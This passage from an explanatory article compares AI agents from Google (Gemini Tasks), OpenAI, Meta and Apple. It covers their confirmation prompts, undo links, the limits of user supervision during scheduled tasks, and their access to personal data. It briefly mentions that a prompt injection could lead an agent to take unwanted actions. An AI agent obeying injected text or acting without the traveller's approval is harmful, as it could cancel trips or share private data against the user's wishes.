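Gemini should ask the traveller before it emails the hotel or moves the dinner. Asking will stop an action the traveller doesn't want, such as cancelling the whole trip. It is less useful against a misread date, because "Move dinner to Sunday?" seems sensible to someone who believes the flight leaves on Saturday night. The request would be easier to check if it also showed the airline's sentence about the new time.

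Google describes several other safeguards. Gemini shows its plan and progress, keeps to websites relevant to the task, and may hand over the browser when a site needs a password or card details. After it changes something in Workspace, it links to the change so the user can undo it. Undoing a change can restore a calendar entry, but it can't reverse consequences such as a missed flight.

Google also warns that these measures do not cover every risk. Users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline, and Google says only that "some tasks" may require confirmation. It advises people not to schedule anything they consider sensitive and calls their active supervision the most important protection. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes users responsible for what Gemini does during a task.

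This advice is hard to reconcile with Google's promotion of an agent that works while the laptop is closed. Travellers save little time if they watch every step, but otherwise they give up what Google considers the main safeguard. Supervision matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because a successful prompt injection could now make Gemini take actions as well as give false answers.

For now, it makes sense to delegate only tasks that are easy to check or reverse, such as drafting a reply or finding the cheapest charger. Rebooking a trip is hard to check and hard to reverse, so it is better not to delegate it, at least until Google publishes how often the agent gets such tasks right.

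### Where rivals get personal data

OpenAI, Meta and Apple also want to offer assistants that act for their users, but they start with different data.

OpenAI's agents are called Dots. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them on more expensive plans in September. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI does not run a large email service, so a Dot can detect the airline's message only if it has permission to read a mailbox at another company, often Google.

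Meta's agent is called Muse. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta has extensive data from Facebook and Instagram, but that data probably shows more about someone's friends and interests than about their travel plans, so Muse would also need access to a mailbox to help with the flight.

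Rijo reports that the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, but this figure is not comparable with Zuckerberg's because it includes people who have never connected an app or given Gemini a task. Google said free Tasks would reach "hundreds of millions of people", but this refers to the number of people who can use the feature rather than the number who actually use it.

Apple's rebuilt Siri uses Google's models but does not rely on Google's store of personal data. Its main source of personal data is the iPhone, which holds messages, photos and mail from several providers. When Apple and Google announced their partnership in January 2026, they said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and servers. If the airline's email is in the phone's mail app, Siri could in principle find it even if the user does not have Gmail.

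People in the EU have to wait for the new Siri, as they do for Tasks. According to TNW, the European Commission rejected all of Apple's proposals, including an 18-month rollout.

### Whether holding the data is an advantage

Google has argued since January that its users benefit because their data is already on its servers. This is largely true for finding information. A Gmail user can connect years of mail and photos in a few taps without giving another company access to them. Google also runs the calendar, the browser and the password manager that an agent needs for many tasks.

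The privacy part of the argument is weaker for an agent, because carrying out a task may send data outside Google that didn't have to leave when Gemini only answered questions. Google warns that Spark may share a user's name, contact details, files and preferences, including information the user may find sensitive, with the websites it visits, some of which Gemini chooses itself.

Google's data also has gaps. It may not include conversations in another company's messaging app, and Personal Intelligence does not support company accounts, where many people keep their travel plans. Google's links to Dropbox and other outside services suggest that Google recognizes the problem. For someone with an iPhone and a mailbox outside Google, Siri may start with more useful data than Gemini.

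Competitors can narrow the gap by asking users for permission. Once someone has connected Gmail to a Dot, the agent can read the same flight email, but a second company then has access to it too. Muse's 10 million accounts show that many people will at least try an agent from a company that doesn't run their mailbox.

Even an agent that knows the user may be unable to act. When Gemini phones a business, it discloses that it is an AI, and businesses can refuse such calls. Steele reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents. Gemini could find a United booking in Gmail but still have to leave the traveller to change it.
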